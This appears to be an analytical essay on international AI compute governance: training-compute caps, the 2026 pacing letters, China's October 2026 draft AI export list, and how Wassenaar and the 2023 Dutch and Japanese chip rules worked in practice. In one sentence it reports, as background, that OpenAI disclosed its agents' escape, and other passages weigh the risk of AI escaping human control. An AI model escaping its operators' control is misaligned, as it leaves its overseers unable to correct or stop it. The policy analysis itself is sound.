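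They also mention a cluster speed of 10^20 operations per second as a possible trigger for closer scrutiny. That is about 100,000 H100s, which could complete a 10^25 FLOP run in three days at the same utilisation. Smaller clusters could complete the same run by taking longer, so a rule with both thresholds would need the limit on training compute to catch them.

In this proposal, countries could begin with a Wassenaar-style arrangement of shared chip lists and voluntary reports on who is buying the chips, then build up to a binding regime. Al Ramiah and colleagues say that anything like Wassenaar would have to become much stronger, because companies and governments gain too much from breaking voluntary agreements. Their final design would not be wholly country-neutral, because its export controls would limit which countries could get chips, as well as classifying buyers and setting quotas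 for them. A regulator could also refuse to renew a chip's licence after someone moved the chip to a prohibited country.

MIRI's draft would place far tighter limits on ordinary computing. Nobody could keep more than 16 H100s, or the equivalent, together outside a monitored site. The draft defines an H100 partly by its TPP, so a measure from American export rules would help set a limit on American companies. Sixteen H100s at 40 per cent utilisation would take 18 days to reach the monitoring threshold and about five years to reach the banned level, so an unmonitored operator would need more chips to secretly complete a banned run in any useful time.

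The limit of 16 is about a fiftieth of the threshold in the American rule of November 2026 for data centres serving Chinese-owned firms. Applying it to everyone would bring nearly every serious AI data centre under supervision. Scher and colleagues accept this disruption because they think the alternative is at least a 10 per cent chance of human extinction. The ban on training would also cover models of a size companies already build. Chinese developers used about 4 × 10^24 FLOP for DeepSeek-R1, four times the proposed maximum. Existing models could stay in use, but further training of them could not exceed 10^23 FLOP.

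The agreement would also restrict some research, because better algorithms let developers do more with the same compute. Inspectors would interview researchers and check that permitted training runs used only approved methods. The United States and China would be the first members of its governing Executive Council. This looks like an agreement between two powers that other countries would be under heavy pressure to join, since those outside it could not own chips capable of dangerous training and might face sanctions.

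*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes tying access to chips more directly to a country's laws. An international agency would certify national regulation of frontier AI, and uncertified countries could not import advanced chips. The United States and its allies could conduct frontier training in a joint project. They would then have both the chips and the most powerful models, so China might see certification as a condition for remaining a customer. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) had already proposed a universal limit, with draft treaty language for a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development.

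Most of these designs apply the same use rule to every member and embargo exports to non-members. They need not name China, but they still discriminate by membership. Their main advantage over a list like Country Group D:5 is that a government can change its status by accepting published obligations, if the existing members let it in.

The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) works in a similar way, and it partly contradicts the claim that a rule must bind the countries that write it. The treaty lets five states keep nuclear weapons, yet 191 states have joined, in return for access to civilian nuclear technology. But India, Pakistan and Israel built weapons outside the treaty, and North Korea did so after leaving it. A rule that favours the countries that write it can attract others that have more to gain from trade than from the forbidden technology, but a country that wants that technology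 as much as they do will probably insist on the same limits for everyone.

Governments could begin with a less ambitious step. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposed that American cloud companies check the identity of anyone using more than a set amount of compute and report high-risk customers to the government. The companies could also refuse large amounts of compute to firms on the Entity List. Egan and Heim opposed a blanket ban on Chinese cloud customers, partly because a company can cut off rented computing power at any time but cannot take back a chip it has sold.

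### The calls in 2026 to pace AI

Employees of the leading AI companies added their support to the idea of a common limit a week after OpenAI disclosed its agents' escape. Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that their statement, "Pacing the Frontier", appeared on 28 July with more than 1,200 signatures, including those of senior executives. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed it, and Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed it.

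Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* reprints the full text of the employees' letter. They ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They do not yet ask anyone to slow down, and their request is more limited than some of the coverage suggested. They say that competition discourages each company and country from slowing down alone, but they do not mention China, chip exports or a compute threshold.

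People with very different plans could therefore sign. Dean Ball of OpenAI thought the United States and China would be enough at first. His colleague Micah Carroll wanted the option of an internationally coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban. MIRI's Nate Soares complained that the signatories had played down the danger. The letter's vagueness probably helped attract signatures, but it also makes the letter weak evidence of support for any particular regime.

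*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026) set out a plan with three steps. Independent evaluators would work inside AI companies, companies in democracies would agree on standards and limits, and democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones "to the extent this is possible". Amodei thought coordinated pacing could give developers more time for safety work without sacrificing the American lead.

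Amodei is more explicit about chips in his November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He describes the international step as seeking coordination with China on AI safety "while also holding the line on export controls". He welcomes American efforts to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, but rejects a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", in part because he believes an authoritarian state must not build powerful AI first. He also outlines legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that builds better AI, and broader measures to pace the frontier.

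Amodei therefore combines activity-based rules for AI companies with actor-based controls on chips. The two are compatible, since a government can slow its own laboratories and also try to keep a rival from overtaking them. But he is not asking for the same rules for every country, because China would coordinate on safety while the United States continued by law to deny it the best chips.

In September, the New York State Assembly (2026) published a letter asking all frontier laboratories to negotiate a pacing framework that outsiders can verify, alongside government action. Companies could start such a deal before governments agreed on anything, but the signatories would still worry about competitors that stayed out. The Toda Peace Institute wants governments to go further than Amodei does, arguing that a danger on the scale he describes calls for more than a coalition of democracies. It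 proposes a United Nations process on verification and, eventually, a body with wider legitimacy that would certify the most dangerous systems and restrict them where necessary.

### Shared danger and the advantage of being ahead

Two countries can race to develop AI even if both fear it could lead to the same disaster. Axios calls the AI companies' situation a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by racing, whatever the other does, but both would be better off if neither raced. Whether countries are in the same situation depends on how large they think the danger is.

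Suppose a country gains 20 points by racing while its rival holds back, and the rival loses 20. A disaster would cost both countries 500. The chance of one is zero if both hold back, 5 per cent if one races and 8 per cent if both do. A country that races alone can expect 20 − (0.05 × 500), or −5. The first country's expected results are:

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| First country holds back | 0 | −45 |
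| First country races | −5 | −40 |

If the rival holds back, holding back is better too. If the rival races, racing is slightly better. Both countries would then keep an agreement to hold back as long as each trusted the other to keep it. More generally, such an agreement removes the temptation to cheat when:

added risk from racing alone × cost of disaster > gain from being ahead

If each country instead thought that racing alone carried a 2 per cent risk and racing together 5 per cent, racing alone would be worth 20 − 10, or +10. Each country would then gain by cheating, and the situation would become a prisoner's dilemma. The numbers are invented, but they show that a shared danger deters cheating only if both governments believe it is large compared with what they could win. If only one does, its rival has a reason to sign and then cheat, which makes inspection more important.

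Some Chinese and Western scientists already agree about the danger of AI. The Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* records their joint statement, which recommends ways to reduce AI risks. But governments decide national strategy, and Scher and colleagues judged in 2025 that neither the American nor the Chinese government was worried enough to agree to a halt.

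To the claim that America must stay ahead, supporters of common rules point out that a lead over China offers no protection from an American system that its developers cannot control, and that controls on Chinese customers do not limit American laboratories' compute. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What*, agrees with Amodei that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but asks why anyone should assume that the United States would still control an AI powerful enough to give it overwhelming dominance.

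Rivalry does not rule out agreement either. AI Frontiers' *America First Meets Safety First* notes that the United States and the Soviet Union signed arms control agreements while competing for nuclear dominance and for sales of civilian nuclear technology.

Supporters of denial can answer that the danger is only partly shared. An AI system that escapes human control threatens everyone, including the government that built it, but a government that uses AI to suppress dissent or attack a neighbour expects to benefit. The fears of others give it no reason to stop, and a limit on the size of training runs would still allow it to use smaller models for repression. This is a strong argument against replacing all controls on China with a common training limit, but a much weaker one against a common limit aimed only at loss of control.

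An identical ceiling on training compute would affect America and China differently, because it helps the country that is behind. At 40 per cent utilisation, 1,000 H100s can reach MIRI's ceiling of 10^24 FLOP in about a month, and China's large AI companies have far more chips than that. America could use its extra chips to train more models and serve more users, but not to train a larger model. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their agreement would give up the American technological lead.

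A speed limit, which sets how quickly each country may move to more powerful models, would tend to keep the countries in their current ranking, making it easier for the United States to accept and harder for China. Salib (2026) argues in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China will not agree to a pacing deal that leaves it permanently in second place. He thinks the United States should be ready to threaten "throttling", or holding China back, to encourage a mutual deal.

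Export controls could serve as that threat, which would make denial a way to reach common rules rather than an alternative to them. But the threat would work only if Washington were willing to relax the controls once China accepted limits, and Amodei wants to keep the controls.

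## China's case against supplier controls, and its own AI export list

China's objections to supplier controls are older than the dispute over AI chips, and they apply to Wassenaar as well as to American law. Chinese officials argue that supplier countries discriminate against everyone outside their group when they decide among themselves who may buy a technology, even if their list names no country. In October 2026 China drafted its own controls on advanced AI in country-neutral language, so we can now compare what it does with what it has argued.

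### How a list without names can discriminate

Suppose a Turkish firm and a Vietnamese firm each order the same machine tool from a German company, and the tool is on Wassenaar's Sensitive List. If Germany refuses the Vietnamese sale, it must notify the other 41 members, so most other likely suppliers learn of the refusal. Germany doesn't have to report refusing the Turkish sale, because Turkey is a member. Unlike Vietnamese officials, Turkish officials also help decide what goes on the list.

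China has made this complaint in official papers for more than twenty years. *China's Non-Proliferation Policy and Measures*, a December 2003 white paper, called for fair and non-discriminatory rules and criticised double standards. *China's Export Controls*, a 2021 white paper, accepted that countries need export controls but objected to their use against peaceful trade. China wants the United Nations, where every country has a seat, to play the central role in setting the rules.

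China has nonetheless tried to join supplier groups. In 2004 it entered the Nuclear Suppliers Group, an informal body that controls nuclear goods, and applied to the equivalent group for missile technology, which did not admit it. It also held talks with Wassenaar's members in the mid-2000s. Since 2016 it has opposed India's admission to the nuclear group on the grounds that India has not signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and has asked for one standard for all countries outside the treaty. China therefore seems to object more to being excluded from supplier groups than to suppliers setting conditions.

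Many developing countries share the complaint. The Non-Aligned Movement, a bloc of about 120 states, has repeatedly objected in its summit documents to "undue restrictions" on peaceful-use exports to developing countries. It wants control arrangements to be transparent and open to every state. The main developing-country bloc at the United Nations, the Group of 77 and China, rejected "technological monopolies" that hold back poorer countries at its summit in Havana in September 2023.

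India used to make the same case against supplier groups, then joined Wassenaar in December 2017. This suggests that membership can satisfy a large country that objects to being left out. Membership would do less for a small country that makes none of the listed goods, because Wassenaar's criteria favour states that produce or export arms or industrial equipment.

### From the General Assembly to the WTO

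In December 2021 the UN General Assembly adopted a China-sponsored resolution, "Promoting international cooperation on peaceful uses in the context of international security". It urged governments not to restrict peaceful trade in ways that were incompatible with their obligations, and asked the Secretary-General to collect their views. The United States and most of its allies voted against it, fearing it would weaken the existing control regimes. The Assembly adopted a follow-up in 2022.

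These resolutions are not binding. They leave governments' non-proliferation duties intact, so a supplier can endorse the right to peaceful use and still refuse a sale it thinks is for military use. Wassenaar's members had the same difficulty with their promise not to impede "bona fide civil transactions".

China accepts some universal limits on trade. It voted for Security Council Resolution 1540 of 2004, which requires every state to control exports that could help build nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. No treaty or Security Council decision puts advanced AI in that category. The argument that suppliers lack a mandate is therefore stronger against controls on AI chips than against controls on centrifuge parts, although American officials say AI could help design such weapons.

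President Xi Jinping applied the argument to AI on 18 October 2023, when he announced the Global AI Governance Initiative, a short statement of principles. The US government had tightened its chip rules the day before. In the initiative, China claimed equal rights for all countries to develop and use AI, whatever their size or social system. It opposed "exclusive groups" that obstruct other countries' development of AI, and unilateral measures that disrupt the supply chain. It also called for tests to grade the risks of AI systems, which leaves room for rules based on what a system can do.

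In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, probably with its headquarters in Shanghai. It would give countries outside the Western supplier groups a place to write their own rules. Members would also have a status that non-members lack, which matters for the export list China drafted a year later.

China has also challenged the controls under trade law. In December 2022, two months after the first American chip rule, it requested consultations at the World Trade Organization (WTO), the first stage of a formal dispute. It relied mainly on two WTO rules, one that requires a government to treat its trading partners alike and one that bans most export restrictions other than duties and taxes. The United States replied that the WTO could not judge a matter of national security.

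WTO rules allow an exception for national security, but WTO panels had ruled days earlier that it did not justify American tariffs on steel and aluminium. The United States rejected those rulings. It had also blocked new appointments to the WTO's appeal court, which stopped working in 2019. A losing government can therefore leave a case unresolved by appealing. China's complaint was still at the consultation stage in 2025. A ruling in China's favour would have supported its claim of discrimination but would probably not have changed American policy.

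A country-neutral chip rule would address only half of the complaint. It would treat trading partners alike, at least on paper, but it would still restrict exports, so the supplier would still need the security exception. China would need the same exception to defend several of its own controls.

### What China proposed in October 2026

On 16 October 2026 China's commerce and science ministries published Announcement No. 48, *两部门就修订中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录公开征求意见* (2026). It proposes adding 40 technologies to China's catalogue of those that are banned from export or need an export licence: 23 in AI, five in medicine and biology, and 12 in solar power. The public had until 15 November to comment.

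The ministry's spokesperson described the revision as routine in an interview published by CCTV News, *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026). China has had such a catalogue since 2001 and revised it for the fourth time in July 2025, according to *輸出禁止・輸出制限技術目録の改正* (2025), a guide from Japan's trade promotion agency, JETRO. An earlier revision, in August 2020, was far from routine. Two weeks after President Trump ordered ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business, China added technology for personalised recommendations to the catalogue. The entry named neither TikTok nor the United States, but it gave Beijing a veto over the sale of TikTok's algorithm.

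For AI models, the thresholds appear in an annex to the 2026 announcement. Rong (2026), in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, an article in the magazine Nanfengchuang, reports that a model's core technology would need a licence if it met any one of these tests:

- its training took at least 10^26 FLOP
- it has at least two trillion parameters
- its capability is among the top ten in the world

A developer can reach the size limit long before the compute limit. A two-trillion-parameter model that used every parameter on every token would reach 10^26 FLOP after about 8 trillion tokens:

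10^26 ÷ (6 × 2 × 10^12) ≈ 8.3 × 10^12

If the same model used only 100 billion parameters on each token, it would need about 170 trillion tokens to reach the compute limit. Developers often build large models to be sparse in this way to save computing power, so the size test probably covers some models that the compute test would miss.

The ranking test is the hardest of the three to apply in advance. A company can count its model's parameters, but whether the model is in the top ten depends on which ranking officials use and what other companies have released that month. One practical merit of the test is that an older model no longer meets it once better models push it out of the top ten, so no one has to revise a number.

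Rong names Kimi K3, Qwen3.8-Max and ERNIE 5.0 as models with more than two trillion parameters. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion, but Rong counts it among the top ten. Most of these models would still fall outside the draft rules, which exclude technology already public through open-source release or academic papers. The exclusion would not cover ERNIE 5.0, because it is closed. Caixin's *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026) reports that developers could get automatic licences for future open releases.

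This exemption leaves a large gap if the controls are meant to keep dangerous capabilities from spreading. Anyone can download an open model, including the criminals Chinese officials mention when they explain the controls. The exemption makes more sense if their purpose is partly commercial, since open models have won Chinese companies many foreign users, while a closed model is worth more to a foreign buyer.

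According to Rong, other entries would require companies to get licences to transfer designs for processors made with 14-nanometre or finer manufacturing, or technology for linking 10,000 or more AI chips. Companies could still sell finished chips. Some AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks by themselves, would also need a licence, such as those that can break a job into 20 or more steps with high accuracy.

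The outright bans would cover models trained on "core data", the most sensitive class of national data under Chinese law, and high-performance agents built mainly for defence, critical infrastructure or central government work. The ban on agents comes closer than anything in the American chip rules to a control based on how AI is used. But it protects Chinese systems from exposure, and would not stop a Chinese laboratory from building the same agent for use at home.

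### How much discretion the ministry keeps

The announcement names no destination, and the spokesperson said the revision was not aimed at any particular country, region or entity. The omission looks deliberate, because China's licensing catalogue for dual-use goods does single out Myanmar, Laos and Afghanistan for some chemicals that drug makers use, as China Briefing's *Dual-Use Items and Technology Import/Export License Management Catalogue* (2026) shows.

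Licensing could still treat countries very differently. Suppose a Chinese company wants to install a closed model with three trillion parameters on a customer's computers in Brazil. This counts as an export of restricted technology because the model leaves China. Under China's general rules on technology exports, the company must apply to the ministry before it starts serious negotiations, and officials have 30 working days to decide. If they approve, the company negotiates a contract and then applies for the final licence. Nothing in the announcement requires officials to treat a customer in Texas the same way.

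The company could avoid the licence by keeping the model in China and letting the Brazilian customer use it over the internet. It could also run the model on its own cloud servers abroad, for which the ministry promises automatic licences. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) also distinguishes between deploying a model overseas and offering access to it. The draft restricts foreigners' possession of Chinese technology much more than their use of it. The American rule of November 2026, by contrast, was a response to Chinese companies' ability to train models on chips they don't own.

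From 16 October until the revised catalogue takes effect, exporters must register before they transfer ownership of a listed technology abroad, license it for use abroad or let a foreigner take control of its owner. They have to state the recipient, the destination, the intended use and the expected price, even for exports they had already begun. Registering does not itself block an export, and Yuyuan Tantian's *“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事* (2026), a commentary from an account linked to China's state broadcaster, says that DeepSeek and MiniMax registered without trouble. But the ministry will know which countries are buying what before it settles its licensing policy.

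The draft probably includes foreign takeovers partly because of Manus, a Chinese AI agent company. By Rong's account, Manus moved its headquarters and core staff to Singapore in the summer of 2025, and Meta announced in December that it would buy the company for between $2 billion and $2.5 billion. Chinese ministries began investigating within two weeks and prohibited the purchase in April 2026. Manus abandoned the sale in August. Had the draft been in force, officials could have relied on the catalogue from the start, provided the agent met its technical limits.

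The draft also favours members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, though it names no countries. The ministry promises "more convenience and support" for technology exports that members need for training, sharing technology and writing rules together, so a member could get easier terms than a non-member for the same model. China can reply that it has invited other countries to join and that poorer members need the help. But it would still be using membership of an organisation it founded to decide who gets technology more easily, which is close to what it objects to in supplier groups.

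Yuyuan Tantian contrasts the draft with American policy, which it says sorts countries by group and political camp. It praises China's standards as transparent, non-discriminatory and based on objective technical measures. In the same passage, it says the system will allow "targeted interception" of transfers that threaten national security. The two claims are compatible if officials use the technical measures to decide what needs a licence and then judge buyers one at a time, much as Wassenaar's members do.

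### The American control on model weights

The 10^26 FLOP test matches the threshold in the American AI Diffusion Rule. The United States formally repealed that rule's control on model weights a month after China published its draft. The two rules would have worked similarly, although the United States was much more open in its rule about which countries it trusted.

| | American control on weights, 2025–26 | China's draft of October 2026 |
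|---|---|---|
| Technical test | At least 10^26 operations in training | 10^26 FLOP, two trillion parameters or a top-ten capability |
| Open models | Exempt | Exempt if already public; automatic licences for new releases |
| Destination | Licence required worldwide, with exemptions for close partners and refusal for rivals | No country named; easier terms for members of the World AI Cooperation Organization |
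| Use over the internet | Not covered by the control on weights | Not covered |
| Status | Never enforced, then repealed | Under consultation, with registration already compulsory |

Chinese officials may have borrowed the American number or chosen it independently because it is round and easy to explain. Either way, two rival governments have now drafted model controls with the same measure and figure, without negotiating. They would agree more easily on what counts as a large training run than on who may receive the resulting model.

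The United States has also tried a control that applied to every destination. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get a licence before exporting its Mythos and Fable models anywhere or giving any foreign person, including its own foreign employees, access to them, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). *贸易相关措施与法律服务周报* (2026), a weekly bulletin from a Shenzhen trade agency, reports that the department had withdrawn the order by early July.

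Model files are so easy to copy that a government may want to control their export to every country, even when it is concerned about a particular rival.

### Minerals, Japan and China's answer

China uses neutral language about AI, but it has also imposed a series of controls aimed at named countries. Its controls on gallium and germanium show how easily a country-neutral rule can become a targeted one. Manufacturers use these metals in chips and infrared equipment, and China produces most of the world's supply. From August 2023, Chinese exporters needed a licence to ship them to any country. On 3 December 2024, a day after Washington tightened its chip controls, the commerce ministry announced that it would in principle refuse to license their export to the United States. The ban also covered antimony, a metal used in ammunition.

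The ministry already had a licensing system for gallium and germanium, so it could turn a country-neutral control into an embargo on one buyer by issuing a short notice. It could relax the embargo just as quickly. On 9 November 2025, during a truce in the trade war, the commerce ministry (2025) suspended the ban until 27 November 2026.

A control with no named target can serve the same purpose. In October 2025 the ministry's *公布对稀土相关技术实施出口管制的决定* (2025) restricted technology for mining and processing rare earths, metals used in strong magnets. It also required exporters to get a licence for unlisted goods if they knew the goods would substantially help someone mine rare earths or make magnets abroad. This activity-based control covered every country, but because China dominates the industry, it would mostly have hindered countries trying to build an alternative to Chinese supply. China suspended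 it a month later as part of the same truce.

In 2014 the WTO's appeal judges found that China's export quotas on rare earths and two other metals broke trade rules, although the quotas applied to all foreign buyers. China had defended them as a way to conserve resources. The case supports China's general point that a measure can discriminate without naming targets, because the quotas gave Chinese factories an advantage over foreign ones.

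China usually answers that it targets countries only when they have targeted it first. Its 2020 export control law allows reciprocal measures against a country that abuses export controls to harm China. In June 2026, China put ten American entities on its export control list, a move that Geopolitechs' *Beijing's Calibrated Response to the 1260H Designations* describes as a reply to the Pentagon's list of companies it links to the Chinese military. In August, the ministry tightened controls on drone-related exports to the United States after American restrictions on Chinese equipment and companies. CISTEC's *米連邦通信委員会（FCC）等による措置に対する中国の一連の対抗措置* (2026), a briefing from a Japanese export control centre, quotes the ministry as saying it had no choice but to respond.

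A government can prefer neutral rules and still retaliate, just as it can oppose tariffs in principle and still impose them on a country that taxes its exports. If retaliation were China's only reason for targeting countries, an American offer to drop country names from its controls might persuade China to do the same.

The measures against Japan are harder to explain this way. In January 2026 China banned all dual-use exports to Japanese military users, and to anyone else whose use of the goods would strengthen Japan's armed forces. In February it listed 40 Japanese entities (Jiang and Xiong, 2026, *MOFCOM Announces Tiered Listing of 40 Japanese Entities*). Twenty of them, including parts of Mitsubishi and Kawasaki, went on the stricter of two lists. In its notice, the commerce ministry (2026) cited national security and China's duty to prevent the spread of weapons. It also forbade people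 outside China to pass Chinese dual-use goods to those 20, a ban that resembles the American re-export rules that CoCom's European members resented.

*中国出口管制的常态化演进* (Jiang, Xiong and Shi, 2026), an analysis from the Chinese law firm Han Kun, classes the January measure as another policy that clearly targets one country, after the 2024 notice on the United States. It describes Chinese export controls as becoming more targeted.

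China's stated reason for the measures is Japan's growing military strength. Washington gives a similar reason for restricting chip exports to China. Wassenaar's founders allowed for such cases when they agreed to cooperate against a state whose behaviour causes "serious concern". China and the United States could therefore accept the same technical list and still each refuse buyers whose governments it regards as a military threat.

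## What country-neutral lists have restrained in practice

Supporters of controls aimed at China suspect that a shared list restrains very little by itself, because two governments can accept the same list and still refuse different buyers. Wassenaar's defenders reply that officials usually cannot refuse a sale unless some list covers the item. Chip-making equipment is a good test because it was on Wassenaar's list from the start and China wanted a lot of it.

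### China's chip factories under Wassenaar

The fullest evidence from the early years comes from *Export Controls* (2002), a study by the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the US government for Congress. Between February 2001 and January 2002, its staff spoke to more than 170 people in governments, companies and universities, visited chip factories in China, and analysed the Commerce Department's licensing records. They also reviewed the reports of sales and refusals that Wassenaar's members had sent to the secretariat in Vienna between 1996 and 2000.

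The auditors tracked China's progress by feature size, the size of the smallest parts on a chip, where smaller is better. They measured it in microns (thousandths of a millimetre).

| Year | China's best (microns) | United States' best (microns) |
|---|---|---|
| 1986 | 5 | 1 |
| 1994–95 | 3 | 0.35 |
| 1997 | 0.8 | 0.25 |
| 1999 | 0.35 | 0.18 |
| 2001–02 | 0.18 | 0.13 |

By the auditors' estimate, China was seven to ten years behind in 1986 and two years or less behind by 2001.

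Wassenaar's list covered the equipment that made this possible. The control threshold was set at equipment for making 0.5-micron features, but European, Japanese and American officials were all licensing sales to China of machines at least two generations more advanced. Exporters had to apply for licenses and usually received them.

The main reason was that the United States was the only member concerned about China's purchases. The others agreed that they should refuse an item if it was critical for military purposes and going to a state that might threaten regional or international stability, but they didn't think chip-making machines for China met that test. The Defense Department objected to this finding, saying that other governments were always willing to discuss American concerns. But the Commerce Department made the same point as the auditors in its comments, and added that restricting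 these sales to China had never been one of Wassenaar's aims.

Members also had little means of knowing how much China was buying in total, a serious weakness in an arrangement meant to prevent "destabilising accumulations". They reported sales of only four of the 127 electronics items on the list, which is the basis for GAO's figure that no export information was shared on 97 per cent of items. They did report totals of refusals for the rest. Only one of the 26 entries for chip-making equipment required reports of sales. If Japan, Germany and the Netherlands had each sold China 50 lithography machines, Wassenaar's reports would not have revealed the total.

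The United States approved most sales too. From 1997 to 2000 it granted about 65 per cent of applications to sell chip-making equipment to China and 78 per cent of those for materials. It returned many of the others without a decision and refused less than one per cent by value.

A senior official at Commerce and another at Defense told the auditors that they used licensing to keep China at least two generations, or three to four years, behind the best commercial factories. No regulation mentioned this, and the Commerce, Defense and State Departments all denied that it was policy, although Commerce wrote in the same comments that it did limit "certain exports" in this way. The United States therefore had an informal policy aimed at China that existed only in licensing decisions. American companies had noticed the practice but could not predict how officials would apply it.

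### A machine refused in New Jersey and sold from Aachen

On 9 May 1998, the US government refused to let Emcore, a New Jersey company, sell a machine to the Hebei Semiconductor Research Institute in China. The machine used metal organic chemical vapour deposition, a process that builds very thin layers of crystal from gases. Manufacturers use it to make compound semiconductors, which go into mobile phones as well as missiles and satellites. Officials feared that the institute would use the machine for military purposes.

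The institute then bought an equivalent machine from Aixtron, a German company based in Aachen, and Emcore lost a sale worth several million dollars. The United States sent Germany a formal diplomatic protest, one of several it made about such sales.

This was an undercut, which Wassenaar's rules allow as long as the second seller's government reports it. By December 2000, this type of machine was the only chip-making equipment on the Sensitive List, whose items require an individual notice of each refusal. Even if it was already on that list in 1998, both governments could have met every reporting deadline and the machine would still have gone to Hebei.

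GAO does not give the German government's reasons. The United States had licensed similar machines for other Chinese buyers, so the two governments probably disagreed about the institute more than about the technology. A more precise list entry would not have settled that disagreement. A senior Wassenaar official told GAO that the only realistic way to relieve the pressure on governments to approve such sales was a rule against undercutting, which the members had never adopted.

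It is hard to tell how often this happened. The auditors found German machines of the same type at two other Chinese institutes to which the United States objected. But when they asked American equipment makers for examples of sales lost to foreign competitors, they got six and could verify only two. The second verified case had more to do with slow paperwork. In 2001 SMIC, a Shanghai chipmaker, cancelled its order with ETEC, a Californian company, because the US licence was taking too long, and bought from a Swedish company instead. The Commerce Department later let ETEC sell SMIC a more advanced machine.

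### What the study could not show

The best objection to the study came from the State Department, which said the auditors had not considered what China would have bought without any controls. It thought China would obviously have bought better machines sooner, with fewer conditions on their use. The auditors replied that it was not appropriate to speculate. That is a weak answer, because a list can slow a buyer down even if most applications succeed. Companies may not apply for sales they expect to lose, and those sales do not appear in the licensing records.

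The starting date also matters because the auditors measured China's progress from 1986, ten years before Wassenaar began. The smallest features on Chinese chips were five times the size of the smallest American ones in 1986, almost nine times in 1994–95, after CoCom's last years, and only about 1.4 times in 2001–02. The gap therefore narrowed after CoCom ended, as one would expect if Wassenaar restrained China less than CoCom had.

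But foreign companies also began investing heavily in Chinese chip factories around 1995. Five of the eight newest factories were joint ventures with firms such as NEC and Philips, and foreign money paid for the other three. These companies brought training and experience as well as machines. The figures cannot show the effect of looser controls separately from that of the investment. The two are also connected, since stricter controls would have stopped some of the factories from getting equipment.

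The Defense Department thought China was closer to two generations behind than one. It pointed to a press release in which SMIC described its production as 0.25 microns, and to a RAND Corporation study that put China six to eight years behind. The auditors answered that the RAND study relied on data from 1997, whereas they had visited the factories. They conceded in their notes that the newest factories were not yet producing at full capacity. "Two years or less" therefore fairly describes the best equipment in China, but not what most Chinese factories were making.

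The departments also complained that nobody had shown any of these chips reaching the Chinese military. American licences limited what a factory could make with the equipment, but US officials in China had not checked any of the equipment in five years. The auditors argued that the danger was the cumulative effect of many sales, which officials would not see by judging one licence at a time.

The members disagreed about the country discussed so far, and a neutral list might work much better against a buyer that everyone distrusts. Even Iran was not such a buyer. Washington had insisted that every founding member have a policy against arming it, but Russia's representative told the auditors that his government regarded Iran as a "normal country" for export control purposes.

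### The Dutch and Japanese rules of 2023

By 2019 at least one other supplier country had begun to treat China as a concern, and a neutral list then proved useful. Wassenaar's lithography entry covers machines that use light with a wavelength shorter than 193 nanometres. ASML's EUV machines use light of 13.5 nanometres, so they had always needed an export licence. When Washington pressed the Dutch government to keep them out of China, the Dutch withheld the licence and did not need to write a new rule.

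The older DUV machines were a different matter. They use light of exactly 193 nanometres, so they miss the first test. A second test catches machines that can print features of 45 nanometres or less, which the list calculates like this:

feature size = 0.35 × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture

Numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the lens can use. For ASML's best DUV machines it is 1.35, which gives 0.35 × 193 ÷ 1.35, or about 50 nanometres. The machines therefore fell just outside the control, although Chinese factories could use them to make much finer features.

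Wassenaar's members would have needed Russia's consent to control the chip-making equipment through the arrangement. Japan and the Netherlands instead reached an understanding with the United States in January 2023 and wrote national rules. Japan added 23 types of equipment to its control list from 23 July. Its trade minister, Yasutoshi Nishimura, said the government had no particular country in mind. The Dutch trade minister, Liesje Schreinemacher, announced her government's plans in a letter to parliament that mentioned neither China nor ASML. The Dutch rule took effect on 1 September.

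The texts confirm what the ministers said. EU law lets a member state keep its own control list alongside the common one, and these national lists apply to exports to all destinations outside the EU unless an entry provides otherwise, according to Global Sanctions' *EU publishes compilation of national dual-use control lists* (2026). A listed ASML machine needed a licence whether it was going to Texas or Shanghai. The Dutch government selected the DUV machines by overlay, which is how accurately a machine lines up each layer of a chip with the one below. The limit was 1.5 nanometres, so the control covered ASML's NXT:2000i, at 1.4, but not the older NXT:1980Di, at 1.6.

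In practice, Japan and the Netherlands both treated some destinations very differently from others. Japanese exporters could use a simplified general licence for 42 countries and regions, including the United States, South Korea and Taiwan, but had to apply for a licence for each sale to China. The Dutch government at first licensed ASML to keep shipping some of the newly controlled machines, then partly revoked that licence at the end of 2023. ASML said the revocation affected a small number of customers in China.

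Neither rule reduced China's overall purchases. China's share of ASML's machine sales rose from 14 per cent in 2022 to 29 per cent in 2023, and at least half of Japan's exports of chip-making equipment went to China in each of the three quarters to March 2024. The rules denied China a narrow range of the best equipment but did not restrict most of the trade. Chinese factories were buying older machines, and they had months of warning to order the restricted ones.

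The United States considered that insufficient. According to WorldECR's *EU moves to consolidate export control powers after Russia blocks multilateral agreements* (2025), which summarises a European Parliament briefing, the United States extended its own controls to two older generations of ASML machines in October 2023 without Dutch agreement. In September 2024 the Dutch government took over the licensing of those machines, again under a rule that named no country.

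Neutral wording did not placate China either. Its commerce ministry called the Japanese rule an abuse of export controls and a serious departure from free trade. China also asked at the World Trade Organization for an explanation of the three-country understanding. On 3 July 2023, three days after the Dutch government published its rule, China announced export licensing for gallium and germanium. Chinese officials said the measure was not aimed at any country, as Japanese officials had said of theirs.

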